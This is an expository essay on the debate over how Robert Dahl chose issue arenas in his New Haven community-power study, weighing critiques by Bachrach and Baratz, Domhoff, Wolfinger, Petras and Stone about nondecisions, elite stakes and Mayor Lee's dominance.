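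Bachrach and Baratz revised their definition in *Power and Poverty* (1970), which also reported their research in Baltimore. A key issue now had to involve a genuine challenge to the power or authority of those who currently dominate policymaking. The new definition is more precise about what is being challenged, but it is also more circular, because researchers must already know who dominates before they can choose the issues they would study to find out.

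Bachrach and Baratz's test does not have to work this way. A researcher could write down the community's dominant values at the start, then ask several people to classify issues by those values without knowing how the issues turned out. If the classifiers mostly agreed, the test would be reasonably objective for this purpose, even though it relied on judgment. If an elite then lost many of the issues marked as challenges to those values, that would be evidence against its dominance. Bachrach and Baratz did not propose these precautions in their article.

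### The defense by Merelman and Wolfinger

Richard Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, named the new critics "neo-elitists" and objected that their position was difficult to refute. He appealed to the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory be open to falsification. Open conflict at least lets a researcher see who wins. A researcher who treats agreement as a "false consensus" that an elite has produced needs some way to tell it from ordinary agreement, or both conflict and agreement will confirm the theory.

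Merelman also argued that people would not keep deferring to a group that never showed its strength. He granted that no sign of power is infallible, but thought that past and present displays of power were the most reliable guide to what people expect and fear. If nobody in a city dares to oppose the bankers, there should be occasions when the bankers punished or defeated an opponent, and the decisional method can find those occasions.

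Merelman's argument is a good reply to the idea that power can leave no trace. It works less well for a study of a short period, because one memorable defeat might discourage opponents for twenty years. If a group had won a decisive fight over school taxes in the 1930s, its victory would not appear in Dahl's list of school decisions, which begins in 1953. The argument therefore gives researchers a reason to look further back in time, but it does not show that studying three arenas in the 1950s was enough.

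The evidence in the critics' own cases was also more mixed than it first appeared. Scholars often cited *Small Town in Mass Society*, Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a village they called Springdale, to show that a local elite could keep issues from arising. But Wolfinger pointed out that Springdale's Community Club pressed the village board to act, and that once a measure had enough support, the board gave way to keep its backers from running rival candidates. Fear of how others would react did influence decisions in Springdale, but in this case the officeholders were the ones who were afraid.

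In a similar case, the sociologist Delbert Miller used the reputational method in Seattle and identified a power structure of big businessmen. He also reported that the most important issue of the period was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted agreements that make union membership a condition of employment. Most of the businessmen favored it but were afraid to support it in public, and it failed. The proposal surely challenged established rules, so it would have been a key issue by Bachrach and Baratz's test, yet the people who kept quiet about it were the supposed elite. A researcher who finds silence on an issue still has to establish who is afraid of whom.

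Wolfinger also complained more generally that nobody had managed to do research on nondecisions, and that the concept had become too loose to guide any. *Power and Poverty* defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger observed that, by this definition, a decision-maker seems to make a nondecision every time he wins. The examples from Baltimore included conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They even included the main business association's support for racial integration, on the ground that it isolated militant Black residents. If all of these are nondecisions, a researcher cannot use the category to choose which matters to investigate.

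Wolfinger concluded that the idea was superfluous because political scientists were already studying most of its components, such as the effects of different forms of city government, under other names. This goes too far, because something that is hard to measure may still be common. If the components affect who gets what in a city, a study of who governs ought to take account of them, whatever they are called.

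Michael Parenti, another critic of the pluralists, suggested a more practical version of the idea, which was to look for a widely felt deprivation that fails to become an issue because the people who suffer it cannot force a confrontation. A researcher could survey residents about their grievances and compare the answers with what officials had debated. Bachrach and Baratz conducted a survey in Baltimore, but according to Wolfinger they hardly reported it. The comparison would have produced a list of possible nonissues that did not depend on the researcher's theory of who ruled, but researchers would have needed separate evidence to show why each grievance went no further.

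### Frey's middle position

Frey complained that neither camp would grant much to the other, and that their debating points were obscuring the important problems. He proposed to study nonissues in two phases. The researcher first uses theory, or a comparison with other places, to decide what attempts at influence to expect. Where an expected attempt is missing, he looks for what prevented it. For example, if tenants in nine of ten similar cities have demanded stricter housing inspections, the silence of tenants in the tenth is worth investigating. The researcher would not have the same reason to investigate the absence of a demand that nobody makes anywhere. Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution, which appeared the same year, also relied on comparing cities.

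McFarland had similarly suggested that observers should either state their assumptions about human behavior or compare communities. Comparison helps with choosing issues because the list of expected issues comes from outside the city, so anyone who controls the city's agenda cannot shape it. But comparison misses grievances suppressed in every city. It can also produce false leads, since the tenants in the tenth city may simply have better housing. Debnam added that inaction concerns power in the community only if someone intended it. He criticized Bachrach and Baratz for failing to distinguish deliberate covert control from a general bias in institutions that nobody need have planned.

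Wolfinger read Frey as agreeing with him that researchers need not worry about criteria for selecting issues, because they could usefully study policy one issue at a time. This is sensible for someone who wants to understand urban renewal. But it does not answer Dahl's question of who governed New Haven. Answering that requires combining the issues in some way, and then it matters again which issues the researcher has included.

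Wolfinger thought typologies of issues were more promising. The best known, by Theodore Lowi, separates policies that distribute benefits, regulate conduct, or redistribute resources between broad groups. A typology can show what kinds of issues are missing from a selection, although it does not rank them by importance. Dahl's redevelopment and school decisions were mostly about spending, building and appointments. They included little regulation of private conduct, such as enforcing housing codes or controlling factory smoke. There is no obvious reason why the same people should lead on regulation.

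### An important arena need not be representative

In much of the dispute, an arena's importance was confused with its representativeness. An arena is important if a great deal depends on what happens in it, and representative if its pattern of influence resembles that of the community's decisions as a whole. Polsby's criteria and the rival test both concern importance, so an arena could fully satisfy either one and still be very unrepresentative.

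New Haven's spending on redevelopment was more than eight standard deviations above the national mean, which made the program important there and unusual among cities. But this spending is not evidence that the people who led in redevelopment also led in public health or policing.

The features that make an issue rank high on Polsby's criteria, such as large sums and drastic change, can themselves alter who takes part and who prevails. A program with very large stakes draws in people who ignore routine business. To get federal grants for redevelopment, city officials had to satisfy administrators in Washington who had no role in most local decisions. The city also created new bodies to plan redevelopment and win support for it, whereas the schools already had a board and a professional staff.

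A hypothetical city with ten arenas shows how much the choice of arena could matter. Redevelopment accounts for half of everything at stake, and the other nine arenas share the rest equally. The merchants win 10 percent of the disputes over redevelopment and 60 percent of those in each of the other arenas. A researcher who studies only redevelopment, because it is the most important arena, reports that the merchants win 10 percent of the time. Their average across all ten arenas is 55 percent, or 35 percent if each arena is weighted by what is at stake in it.

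In general, let *m* be the importance of an arena and *w* the group's rate of success there. Then

weighted average of *w* = simple average of *w* + cov(*m*, *w*) / average of *m*,

where cov(*m*, *w*), the covariance, is positive if the group tends to do better in more important arenas and negative if it tends to do worse. The two averages agree only when success has no such connection with importance. A researcher cannot learn whether there is a connection by studying important arenas alone.

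How much this damages the New Haven study depends on which claim is being tested. A single key arena in which the elite regularly lost would refute the ruling-elite theory, even if that arena was not typical. But the pluralists also wanted to describe the city. Polsby wrote in 1968 that research on community power was concerned with "characterizing as a whole the political order of an entire community". For that purpose, a researcher needs arenas that represent the others, or enough arenas to show how they vary.

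Polsby's own expectations made this harder. In a passage that Debnam quotes, Polsby explained that pluralists always study more than one arena because they presume that the same pattern of decision-making is "highly unlikely to reproduce itself" in another. This is a good reason to study more than one arena, but it is an equally good reason not to assume that a fourth would resemble the first three. The more decision-making varied between arenas, the less the pluralists could infer about those they had not studied, although they could still say that the three they had studied differed.

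Frey noted that reconstructing decisions takes so much time and skilled labor that researchers can consider very few issues. He thought methods of studying power should be compared partly by how many issues, and what kinds, they can cover with the same resources. He also thought researchers had to use evidence to settle whether power over one issue goes along with power over others.

Paul Schumaker (1991), in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, later tried a broader selection of 29 issues in Lawrence, Kansas, deliberately including routine matters and nonissues alongside controversial ones. He used interviews and survey research to compare what citizens, officials and other participants wanted with what the city did. Such a selection lets a researcher check whether the people who prevail on controversial matters also prevail on routine ones, which Dahl could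 not do systematically with three arenas chosen for their importance. The researcher still has to decide which nonissues to include, and no official record lists them.

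## The objection that the elite had little at stake in two of the three arenas

Polsby's criteria measure how much an issue matters to a community, but an issue can be very important to a city without mattering much to its richest families, the people whose power is in question. Dahl had found hardly any Notables among the leaders in public education and party nominations, and he counted this against the idea that they ruled New Haven. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the Notables had little reason to take part in either arena. If so, nobody could infer from their absence what would have happened if they had cared.

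Much of the evidence for this objection came from Dahl himself. Many Notables lived in the suburbs, so they could not hold city office or party posts. Most of the Social Notables who lived in the city, and many of the Economic Notables, sent their children to private schools. In a passage that Domhoff quotes, Dahl wrote that "their interest in public schools is ordinarily rather slight."

### Reasons for staying out of a dispute

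Dahl's own 1958 test strengthens the objection, because it required the supposed elite to disagree with other groups. If the Notables had no preference about how teachers were promoted, a decision about promotions could not test their power, whoever made it. By this standard Dahl should have set such cases aside, but he treated the Notables' absence from them as a finding. Such cases are not evidence for elite rule either, which limits what the critics gain from the objection.

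Dahl's method counts successes, which depend on both how often a group tries and how often it wins when it does. Suppose that a city's bankers take a position on 5 of 100 school decisions and get their way on all 5, while the teachers take a position on 80 and get their way on 40. The teachers have eight times as many successes, but the bankers succeed twice as often when they try. Dahl's method would identify the teachers as the leaders, and for most purposes that would be right, since they shaped far more of what the schools did. But it would not show what the bankers could do if they took more interest. Their perfect record doesn't show this either, because they may have picked only fights they expected to win.

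People may also stay out of politics for reasons other than indifference. They may be satisfied with what officials are already doing, expect to lose, or fear the reaction. Dahl gave fear of the reaction as the reason Yale avoided local controversy. The university owned far more tax-exempt property than anyone else in the city, so its officials were sensitive to public hostility. They had a great deal at stake in city politics and stayed out partly for that reason, so a researcher who took their absence as a sign of indifference or contentment would misread it.

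Petras (1970), in *Aseptic Neutrality*, a polemic against Dahl's book, extended the argument to disputes in which the wealthy do take part. He imagined a company with $100 million worth of plant that concedes a five-cent raise to a union. The union wins, but the company still owns the plant and makes the decisions about it. Petras thought the most important decisions concerned jobs, investment and whether a firm stayed in the city. Companies made these decisions privately, so they could not appear in a study of what public officials decided.

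He was right that such decisions affect a city deeply, and the example shows why all defeats shouldn't be counted equally. But it also makes the objection much broader. Bachrach and Baratz doubted whether two of the arenas could reveal the Notables' power over the city government, which Dahl was trying to measure. Control over private investment is a different kind of power, and a group could have a great deal of it while regularly losing arguments at City Hall.

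Wolfinger's answer to the narrower objection was that about a third of the Notables lived in the city and that the Economic Notables all had property interests there. The two lists name 445 different people, so a third would be almost 150, more than enough to fill the leading positions in two party organizations and a school board. Living outside the city can therefore explain only part of the Notables' near-total absence.

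The pluralists could also reply that a group with no views on the schools, the largest item in the city budget, and no preference about who became mayor would not be a ruling elite in Dahl's sense, however easily it might have imposed its views if it had any. Rich people do not always want to govern. Wolfinger pointed out that even in Muncie, the Lynds' usual example of business control, one very wealthy family took no part in civic affairs.

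This reply does not rule out the more modest claim that the Notables got whatever they wanted on the few matters they cared about. Testing that claim would require finding out what the Notables cared about before choosing the arenas. Domhoff complains that Dahl, unlike Hunter in Atlanta, never asked local businessmen or informed observers which issues mattered. Asking only businessmen would have tilted the selection toward their concerns, but Dahl could have added their answers to his own list.

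### The schools and the Board of Finance

In the eight school decisions Dahl traced, nearly everyone who got a proposal adopted or blocked held an official position in the school system. Mayor Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education were the most influential. No Economic Notables took part, and only a handful of Social Notables did.

Domhoff thinks these findings are irrelevant because the decisions were minor and there is no evidence that the city's business leaders cared about them. His examples, such as the eye tests, are matters that bankers are unlikely to have met privately to discuss.

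However, Domhoff's examples leave out the largest item on Dahl's list, the sale of the old high schools to Yale. Elsewhere in the article, he treats Yale's purchase of a high school as part of its major financial support for redevelopment. He also found that eleven Yale trustees, officers and professors were directors of local businesses. The sale was therefore important to an institution that he places near the center of the city's business network, and he cannot fairly describe all eight decisions as minor. Still, the sale does little to help Dahl, because Yale wanted the land and the city wanted to sell, so it did not test who would have won if they had disagreed.

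A more substantial criticism is that Dahl looked at the wrong stage of school policy. As he recognized, business leaders were mainly interested in how much the schools spent. In New Haven, unlike most cities, a Board of Finance controlled that amount. The mayor appointed its members, and Domhoff reports that they came overwhelmingly from the business community. The board had two important powers:

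- It recommended a tax rate, which the 33 elected aldermen could raise but not lower.
- It prepared budget estimates for city departments, which the aldermen could cut but not increase.

Suppose the Board of Education asks for $7 million and the Board of Finance puts $6 million in its estimate. The aldermen can then approve no more than $6 million, even if all 33 want to give the schools $7 million. They may raise the tax rate, but they cannot add the extra revenue to the school budget. Anyone who wanted to hold down school spending would need only a majority on the Board of Finance, and would never have to appear in a dispute about promotions or libraries.

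The rule on tax rates served a somewhat different interest. Property owners would not ordinarily object if the aldermen lowered their taxes, but the city's lenders might, because tax revenue repaid their loans. In 1932, according to Domhoff, the banks refused to lend New Haven any more money, and the aldermen had to raise the tax rate. That episode is better evidence of business power over the city's finances than the board's formal rules are, because the banks made a demand and officials gave in. But it happened 21 years before the first of Dahl's school decisions, during the Depression, when the city could hardly borrow elsewhere, so it is a poor guide to what the banks could do in the 1950s.

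Domhoff concludes that businessmen had a "hammerlock" on the schools and that Lee could do nothing for them without the approval of the business elite. This goes further than the evidence allows, because Lee appointed the Board of Finance and could choose members who agreed with him. Dahl had counted the Board of Education's decisions as evidence of Lee's influence partly because Lee appointed its members. The same reasoning would make Lee's appointments to the Board of Finance a sign of his control over it, unless something made its members more independent.

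Lee may have had to appoint businessmen to keep the confidence of lenders and large taxpayers, and then to accept their judgment. Wolfinger observed that an official's willingness to offend a group depends partly on how much it can hurt him and how much he needs its support. By that reasoning, businessmen could have limited the school budget without ever defeating the mayor in a vote. It is equally possible that Lee appointed friendly businessmen to make his budgets easier for others to accept.

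To decide between these accounts, a researcher would need to find a year when Lee wanted to spend more on the schools than the board did, and see what happened. Domhoff's discussion of the schools contains no such case. He infers the board's power from its legal authority and its members' occupations, the kind of inference Dahl warned against in 1958. The occupations are also fairly weak evidence about the Notables, because a businessman could sit on the board without being one of Dahl's 238 Economic Notables.

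Dahl's own list included school budgets, so he had not ignored money altogether. But to use those budgets as a test, he would have had to trace them back to the decision that set the maximum. If he had shown that the Board of Finance routinely accepted Lee's figures over the objections of large taxpayers, the schools would have provided excellent evidence against elite rule. Wolfinger defended the study by citing the property owners' stake, but that stake was in the total budget and the tax rate. It gave them no particular reason to care who became a principal or how the libraries spent their money, so his reply answers the objection for the budget decisions but does little to answer it for most of the others.

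Critics also identified school issues that Dahl's list left out. *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, notes that most of the important issues that came to a head in the early 1960s concerned the treatment of Black residents. One was busing, which meant transporting pupils between neighborhoods to integrate schools. These disputes came too late for Dahl's list, but they make it hard to dismiss public education as a minor arena. They would have been a good test of whether Black residents could get what they wanted from officials, but a worse test of the Notables' power, since a family with children in private school could be as indifferent to busing as to eye tests. A researcher therefore has to decide whose power to measure before choosing which school decisions to study.

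### Nominations as a way of filling offices

Dahl found that leaders within the two parties chose the candidates for mayor without help from either kind of Notable. Domhoff gives two reasons for disregarding this. The first is that both parties required their leaders to live in the city, which made most Notables ineligible. Notables who lived in the suburbs could not hold party office whether or not the Notables ruled New Haven, so their absence is not evidence either way.

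The residency rule does not make the arena useless as evidence. It did not bar Notables who lived in the city, and those outside could have sponsored candidates, paid party workers or put pressure on party leaders. Dahl's finding is still relevant because it covers help in choosing candidates as well as formal positions. But it is weaker than it first seems, because such help would be harder to detect than a name on a list of party officers.

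Domhoff also argues, more fundamentally, that nominations are a procedure for deciding who will hold an office, not an arena in the same sense as schools or redevelopment. A dispute over a school budget is about what the city should do, while a dispute over a nomination may only be about which of two lawyers with the same opinions gets the job. To show that nominations bear on power, a researcher would have to show that the choice of person changes policy and that the change matters to the business community. Domhoff sees no evidence that the choice of nominee made any difference in New Haven.

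This is a reasonable demand. If every plausible nominee would have followed the same policies on taxes and downtown property, the Notables could let the party leaders choose without harm to their own interests. They could also wait until the parties had chosen and then approach the winner. Domhoff reports that the business community had access to Lee through campaign contributions and personal contact. Petras stressed that money pays for election campaigns and can bring politicians business opportunities during or after their careers. A group with those advantages would have less need to control nominations.

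But a contributor can have access to a politician without influencing him. Contributors may give money to change a candidate's policies, to support policies they already like, or to avoid offending the probable winner. The contributions would be evidence of power if Lee had changed his position to keep them. Wolfinger emphasized the mayor's constant concern with his next election. That concern would have made Lee attentive to both contributors and voters, but it does not by itself show which he would have favored in a conflict between them.

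Domhoff's own account also makes it hard to believe that the choice of mayor was unimportant. He says that people at Yale, including a future dean of its law school, were important backers of Lee's successful campaign in 1953. Lee had previously spent ten years as the university's public relations man. Their support is a sign of influence only if it mattered who became mayor, and if it did matter, the process that put Lee on the ballot is relevant. Domhoff also agrees that Lee and his aides played a very important role in carrying out redevelopment and devised a clever political and fiscal strategy for it. A less capable nominee might have obtained much less federal money.

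Petras argued that wealthy men were absent from politics because local office had lost much of its value to them. When industry was local, manufacturers wanted to control the city government because it could help their firms and weaken the unions. As companies became national and government more centralized, City Hall mattered less to manufacturers, and men of lower status moved into the offices they had left. Petras relied partly on the Lynds, who had described a similar loss of prestige among Muncie's mayors and councilmen.

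The same facts could therefore support two interpretations. Dahl argued that politicians from immigrant families gained real power by winning office, while Petras argued that they inherited offices the rich no longer needed. Petras's interpretation might explain why few manufacturers ran for mayor in the 1920s, but it fits the 1950s less well. By then the mayor was spending large federal grants to clear and rebuild downtown, and any bank or department store there would care about his decisions. The Notables should have cared more about who held the office, yet Dahl still found them absent from the nominations.

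### What redevelopment can show on its own

Both sides agreed that the Notables had a great deal at stake in redevelopment. In Dahl's words, "Few aspects of local policy could be more salient to the Notables" than the effort to save downtown. This leaves redevelopment as the only full test of elite rule. Decisions on the size of the school budget could serve as a partial test, and nominations as a weak one.

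How much this weakens the pluralists' case depends on how good the remaining test is. The invented probabilities used earlier for redevelopment and nominations can show this. Suppose that the schools are as informative as nominations, and that the three findings are independent once one knows whether the Notables ruled. An observer who starts with even odds would then end up as follows:

| Chance that a ruling elite would seldom lead in redevelopment | Probability of elite rule, all three arenas | Probability of elite rule, redevelopment alone |
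|---|---:|---:|
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 17 percent |
| 40 percent | 26 percent | 44 percent |

An observer who discards the schools and nominations still has good reason to reject elite rule if a ruling elite would almost certainly have led redevelopment openly. But if the elite might well have worked through a sympathetic mayor, redevelopment alone gives him little evidence against elite rule.

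Even redevelopment does not fully meet Dahl's requirement that the elite and other groups disagree. Most business leaders wanted a revived downtown, and Lee's program promised one. Dahl offered evidence that they did not direct the program, but not that they had opposed it and lost.

According to Domhoff, Dahl found 27 times as many Notables in redevelopment as chance would predict, but they were still only about 10 percent of the participants. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 0.4 percent. This large overrepresentation supports the critics' explanation that the Notables took part where they had something at stake and were absent elsewhere because they had little. But they were a small minority of those involved, and Dahl gave their numbers little weight, partly because many of them sat on the Citizens Action Commission, which he considered a passive body. Neither percentage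 can show who was in charge without evidence of what the participants did.

Dahl had one piece of evidence that comes closer to a real test. He reported that the Economic Notables had failed to agree on a redevelopment program, or to put one through, even under a Republican mayor who was anxious to keep their support. If their own divisions caused the failure, it is good evidence that they could not govern even where they most wanted to. Domhoff attributes the delay largely to federal and state decisions that no one in New Haven controlled. If he is right, the delay shows little about the Notables' power within the city.

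The objection does much less damage to Dahl's other main finding, that different people led in different arenas. That finding depends only on whether the researchers correctly identified the leaders in each arena, not on whether the Notables cared about schools or nominations. The researchers could not have made this comparison by studying redevelopment alone. The Notables' indifference might even help explain the specialization, since people tend to lead in the areas they care about. Lee was the main exception, because he was influential in all three arenas.

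## The charge that the mayor already dominated these arenas

Lee's influence in all three arenas raises another suspicion about how Dahl chose them, because anyone who looked for leaders there was likely to find the mayor. When the fieldwork began in 1957, Lee had been mayor for more than three years. His appointees ran redevelopment and sat on the Board of Education, the Democrats had already nominated him for mayor four times, and national magazines were praising his program.

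The charge is that Dahl studied arenas that City Hall formally controlled or in which it had already built its reputation, so he was likely to find that the mayor led. This challenges a different part of *Who Governs?* than the objection that the Notables had little at stake. Dahl denied that an elite ruled, but he also claimed that under Lee an elected executive held the city's leadership together. The charge weakens this second claim most if he looked only where the executive was strong.

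### Who made the charge

The charge combines complaints by several critics. Petras came closest to the part about formal control when he objected that Dahl had limited his study to "those issues which government officials decide." He was contrasting officials in general with private corporations, and did not suggest that Dahl had favored the mayor over other officials. But limiting a study to official decisions gives officials a large advantage in any count of successful proposals.

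Domhoff supplied most of the part about reputation. He wrote that Dahl picked his issues in a "completely arbitrary fashion", based on their visibility and apparent importance, and that redevelopment was getting heavy press coverage as Dahl planned the study. He added that Lee and the officials he had appointed had nearly complete control of the program when the study began. Together these remarks come very close to the charge, although Domhoff does not draw the conclusion himself. "Arbitrary" is also the wrong word for what he describes, because choosing issues by their visibility would favor whoever was getting the publicity.

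Clarence Stone, a political scientist known for his work on lasting alliances between city governments and business leaders, sometimes criticizes Dahl on similar grounds. In *Through A Glass Darkly*, Stone and Whelan call Dahl's testing of his theory "selective", meaning that he left several assumptions unexamined, including that the outcomes of decisions indicate power and that legal authority is especially important. They do not accuse him of choosing arenas to suit the mayor, but they point out that Lee's authority was "greatly constrained over wide areas of governance", which is a reason to think that other arenas might have given a different result.

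Stone's earlier work makes the part about formal control harder to accept as it stands. In *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, Stone (1993) argues that public office alone does not enable anyone to do much, because officials need money, expertise and cooperation that private groups control. If he is right, Lee's legal powers could not have guaranteed that he would lead. They could still have made Dahl likely to record him as the leader, since a mayor who announces a proposal and signs the papers gets credit for a success even if others made it possible.

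### Lee's position in redevelopment

Lee's hold on redevelopment was strong by 1957, but he had built much of it himself. The city already had a Redevelopment Agency when he took office in January 1954. According to Stone and Whelan, he arranged for it to answer to the mayor rather than the Board of Aldermen, which was possible because most of its money came from federal and foundation grants. The aldermen therefore had little say in the city's largest program.

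In February 1955 Lee put Edward Logue, a Yale-trained lawyer who had worked on his 1953 campaign, in charge of all city departments involved in redevelopment. Lee and Logue thought the redevelopment agency's director was incompetent and replaced him, first with a consultant and then with Ralph Taylor, an experienced director from another city. By the time the researchers arrived, the program's senior officials owed their positions to the mayor.

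Redevelopment was not clearly Lee's issue when he first won in 1953. Domhoff read one local newspaper's detailed coverage of the campaign and found no sign that Lee had stressed it. The Republican mayor, William Celentano, talked about the city's plans more than Lee did. Lee became known for redevelopment only over the next three years, so a study designed in 1953 might have treated it quite differently.

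The behavior of the Citizens Action Commission was part of Dahl's evidence. Lee described its members to Dahl as "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven", meaning that they had wealth, prestige and followings in business, labor and the university. Ten of the original 18 also belonged to the Chamber of Commerce. But Dahl's interviews with Logue and with Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor who had helped write Lee's platform, show that they set up the commission slowly because they wanted labor leaders and liberals on it as well and did not want the Chamber's people to run everything.

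The commission rarely did more than approve what Lee put before it. Wolfinger treated this as common knowledge in the city, and cited a later book reporting that by the early 1960s the commission had a tarnished reputation as the mayor's creature. This is good evidence that the commission was weak, but poor evidence that Lee dominated business, because he had assembled the commission to support his program and its members' approval doesn't show that he overcame their opposition. Businessmen who wanted to change something could also go directly to Lee or Logue.

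### The schools and the nominations

The charge about formal control is most convincing for the schools. Dahl found that the leaders there were Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education, but any mayor who served long enough would have appointed the board's members. If a researcher treats the board members' successes as signs of the mayor's influence, almost every long-serving mayor will appear to lead the schools, even one who chooses members carelessly and then ignores them.

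To show that Lee led, Dahl would have needed cases in which the board did something it would not have done without him. The best evidence would be disputes between Lee and his own appointees, because they would show whether members followed the mayor when they disagreed with him. Without such disputes, it would help to know which proposals began with Lee and which came to him from board members or school officials.

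The schools were also less separate from redevelopment than Dahl's division suggests. Stone lists new school buildings among the benefits that redevelopment produced for its supporters. Replacing the old high schools that Yale bought involved land and construction as much as education, so Lee's leadership in that decision is not entirely independent evidence of his leadership in redevelopment. His part in smaller matters, such as promotion procedures, is better evidence that he influenced the ordinary business of the schools.

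Formal control explains much less about nominations. A mayor had no legal authority over either party's choice of candidate. Lee also had little assurance of success early in his career. He lost the 1949 election by a few hundred votes and the 1951 election by two votes, then won in 1953 by a little over 3,500. He said he ran the third time because friends had presented him with a petition, but according to Dahl's files, Lee organized the petition drive himself.

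The nine elections that Dahl probably covered involved 18 major-party nominations. Lee received the last five Democratic nominations, but he was already mayor for only two of them. Those two are weak evidence of who controlled the party. In 1955, according to a magazine article that Domhoff quotes, Lee won by 20,000 votes and the Democrats took 31 of the 33 seats on the Board of Aldermen. Almost any party would renominate such a candidate, whoever made the decision.

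The three arenas therefore differ in how much they favored Lee, both in his formal powers and in how much of the period came before he took office:

| Arena | Mayor's formal position | Period Dahl covered | Part before Lee took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redevelopment | The agency answered to him from the start of Lee's program | 1950–1958 | 4 of 9 years |
| Schools | He appointed the Board of Education | 1953–1959 | 1 of 7 years |
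| Nominations | No legal authority | 1941–1957 | 7 of 9 elections |

The share of years under Lee is only a rough guide to his dominance. Four of the nine years studied in redevelopment came before he took office, but most of the large projects on Dahl's list took shape after 1954.

### How timing could favor the mayor

Lee was near the height of his reputation when Dahl began his study. In mid-1957, Time's admiring article *Cities Forward Look in Connecticut* credited him with putting New Haven ahead of other New England cities in dealing with slums and downtown decline, and described him watching bulldozers clear Oak Street. That November, Time reported that he had won reelection by a record plurality for the city. Redevelopment was visible partly because Lee promoted it. Domhoff reports that Lee, who hoped to run for governor or senator, had hundreds of copies of such articles mailed to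 potential supporters.

Dahl had better reasons than publicity for choosing redevelopment, chiefly the size of the program, but size raises a similar problem. If energetic mayors tend to produce large programs, a researcher who looks for the largest program will tend to find an energetic mayor. This is a form of selection bias, because the program's size is partly a result of the leadership he wants to measure.

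Domhoff disputes that Lee was responsible for the program's size. He gives most of the credit to Yale and to Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who became a Republican senator from Connecticut and served on the committee that oversaw urban renewal. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 in renewal grants per resident, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston, the next-highest cities. The rest of Connecticut had received $132 per resident, compared with $110 in Massachusetts and $70 in New York. Domhoff takes this as a sign of statewide influence that one city's mayor could hardly have had.

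His figures support part of this argument. Bush's position may explain why other Connecticut cities did somewhat better than cities in Massachusetts. But New Haven received nearly eight times as much per resident as the rest of Connecticut, so most of its advantage must have come from something particular to the city. That could have been Lee's staff, Bush's attachment to Yale, or both. If Lee's staff accounted for even a moderate part of the advantage, Dahl's reason for choosing the arena was connected with the mayor's success.

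Stone also argues that redevelopment appealed to Lee because it was achievable. Federal money was available, a small number of powerful people could carry out a project once they agreed, and the work produced jobs and contracts that helped keep supporters together. School reform offered fewer rewards of this kind. On this account, Lee put his effort into an arena where he could succeed, and Dahl then chose the same arena for study. Together, these choices make redevelopment a poor guide to what the mayor could do elsewhere, though neither was improper.

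The date of the fieldwork also affected which stage of redevelopment the researchers saw. Domhoff found that in 1941 the City Plan Commission, led by a telephone executive, hired the planner Maurice Rotival, whose 1943 report proposed rebuilding the area that included Oak Street. Chamber of Commerce leaders took an active interest, and minutes from November 1953 record them explaining "the entire program" to the newly elected Lee over lunch. These documents are strong evidence that Lee neither came up with redevelopment nor had to persuade the Chamber to want it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that he directed it, because no site had been cleared in the ten years since the plans were made, and Domhoff agrees that Lee and Logue led the work from 1955. Lee also had some connection to the early planning, since he had worked for the Chamber and, as an alderman, had urged the city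 to set up a planning commission.

### How access could favor the mayor

Wolfinger spent a year at City Hall in 1957 and 1958, watching Lee and his principal lieutenants. Most research on local power lacked this kind of direct observation. A year of seeing what a politician worries about and whom he telephones is much more reliable evidence of his motives than his own account in an interview. Wolfinger could draw on what he had seen when he wrote that Lee was constantly concerned with his next election.

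But nobody spent a comparable year at the First New Haven National Bank or in the office of Yale's president. An observer at City Hall sees proposals when they arrive there, and may easily assume that they started there. Domhoff adds that Lee and Logue were Dahl's main informants. Both were ambitious men with a program to promote and reason to give themselves credit.

The Church Street project shows how this could matter. In Dahl's account, Logue thought about the project for months, then drew its boundaries on a map late one night, and the mayor accepted them. Logue had also told Dahl that earlier, after a private plan for downtown collapsed, six of the bank's people met the mayor's representatives in the bank president's office. They told the representatives to let Lee know that the bank was interested only "if we did it right". Harold Grabino of the Redevelopment Agency told one of Dahl's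 assistants that the bank thought the first plan was too modest and wanted something much bigger.

Domhoff treats the bank's demand as an instruction from the people who really held power. The evidence doesn't require so strong a reading, because the bank was stating the terms of its own support, and Logue replied that a larger project would need federal money and strong business backing. Still, Dahl's measure credited influence to anyone who successfully started or stopped a proposal. If the bank's demand turned a modest project into a very large one, the bank deserved a share of the credit, which an account that starts with Logue and his map leaves out.

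The interviews also weaken the charge about access, because the evidence for the bank's role came from Logue and Grabino, who both worked for Lee's program. Taylor, another of Lee's officials, told Dahl that they had pressured Senator Bush to get federal approval for Church Street. Dahl replied that he did not really understand why Bush had been helpful. The researchers still heard about other people's influence despite their closeness to City Hall. The problem was more how they interpreted what they heard, and choosing different arenas would not have fixed that.

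Later accounts of the same project show how credit tends to go to the person who completes a deal. *Power in New Haven* quotes W. L. Miller, who wrote a 1966 book on the city, as saying that downtown redevelopment seemed likely to fail until Lee persuaded the department store Macy's to open a branch. Domhoff quotes a passage from Wolfinger in which Lee renewed contact with Macy's through one of its directors, a member of Yale's governing board whom he had met while negotiating a loan from the university. Both accounts can be correct, but someone who read only Miller's would give Lee nearly all the credit and miss Yale's part in the deal.

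Reliance on memory also made the years before 1954 harder to study. Lee told Dahl that redevelopment in New Haven "began in February of '55", understandably remembering it from the month he put Logue in charge. Wolfinger could check what Lee said about 1957 by watching him, but the team had no observer in Celentano's City Hall, and Domhoff says that Dahl lacked the written records that might have filled the gap. The evidence is therefore better for Lee's years than for Celentano's, and any error in comparing the two mayors is likely to exaggerate the difference between them.

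### The arenas before Lee

That comparison is nevertheless the strongest reply to the charge. Dahl found that earlier mayors had not led the three arenas, as would be expected if the arenas naturally belonged to the mayor. In his account, New Haven's arenas were "independent sovereignties with spheres of influence" before 1953. Their leaders communicated little as long as their policies did not conflict. They usually settled disagreements by bargaining among themselves, with a strong presumption in favor of the status quo.

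A coalition of chieftains briefly replaced this arrangement. Leaders from different arenas coordinate their policies in such a coalition by exchanging information and favors, and none is much more influential than the rest. Under Lee it became an executive-centered coalition, in which the other leaders depend more on the chief executive than he does on them. In the extreme case, he is the only leader with great influence in every part of the coalition. *Who Governs?* describes the two patterns as differing in degree, so people could reasonably disagree about exactly when Lee's coalition became centered on him.

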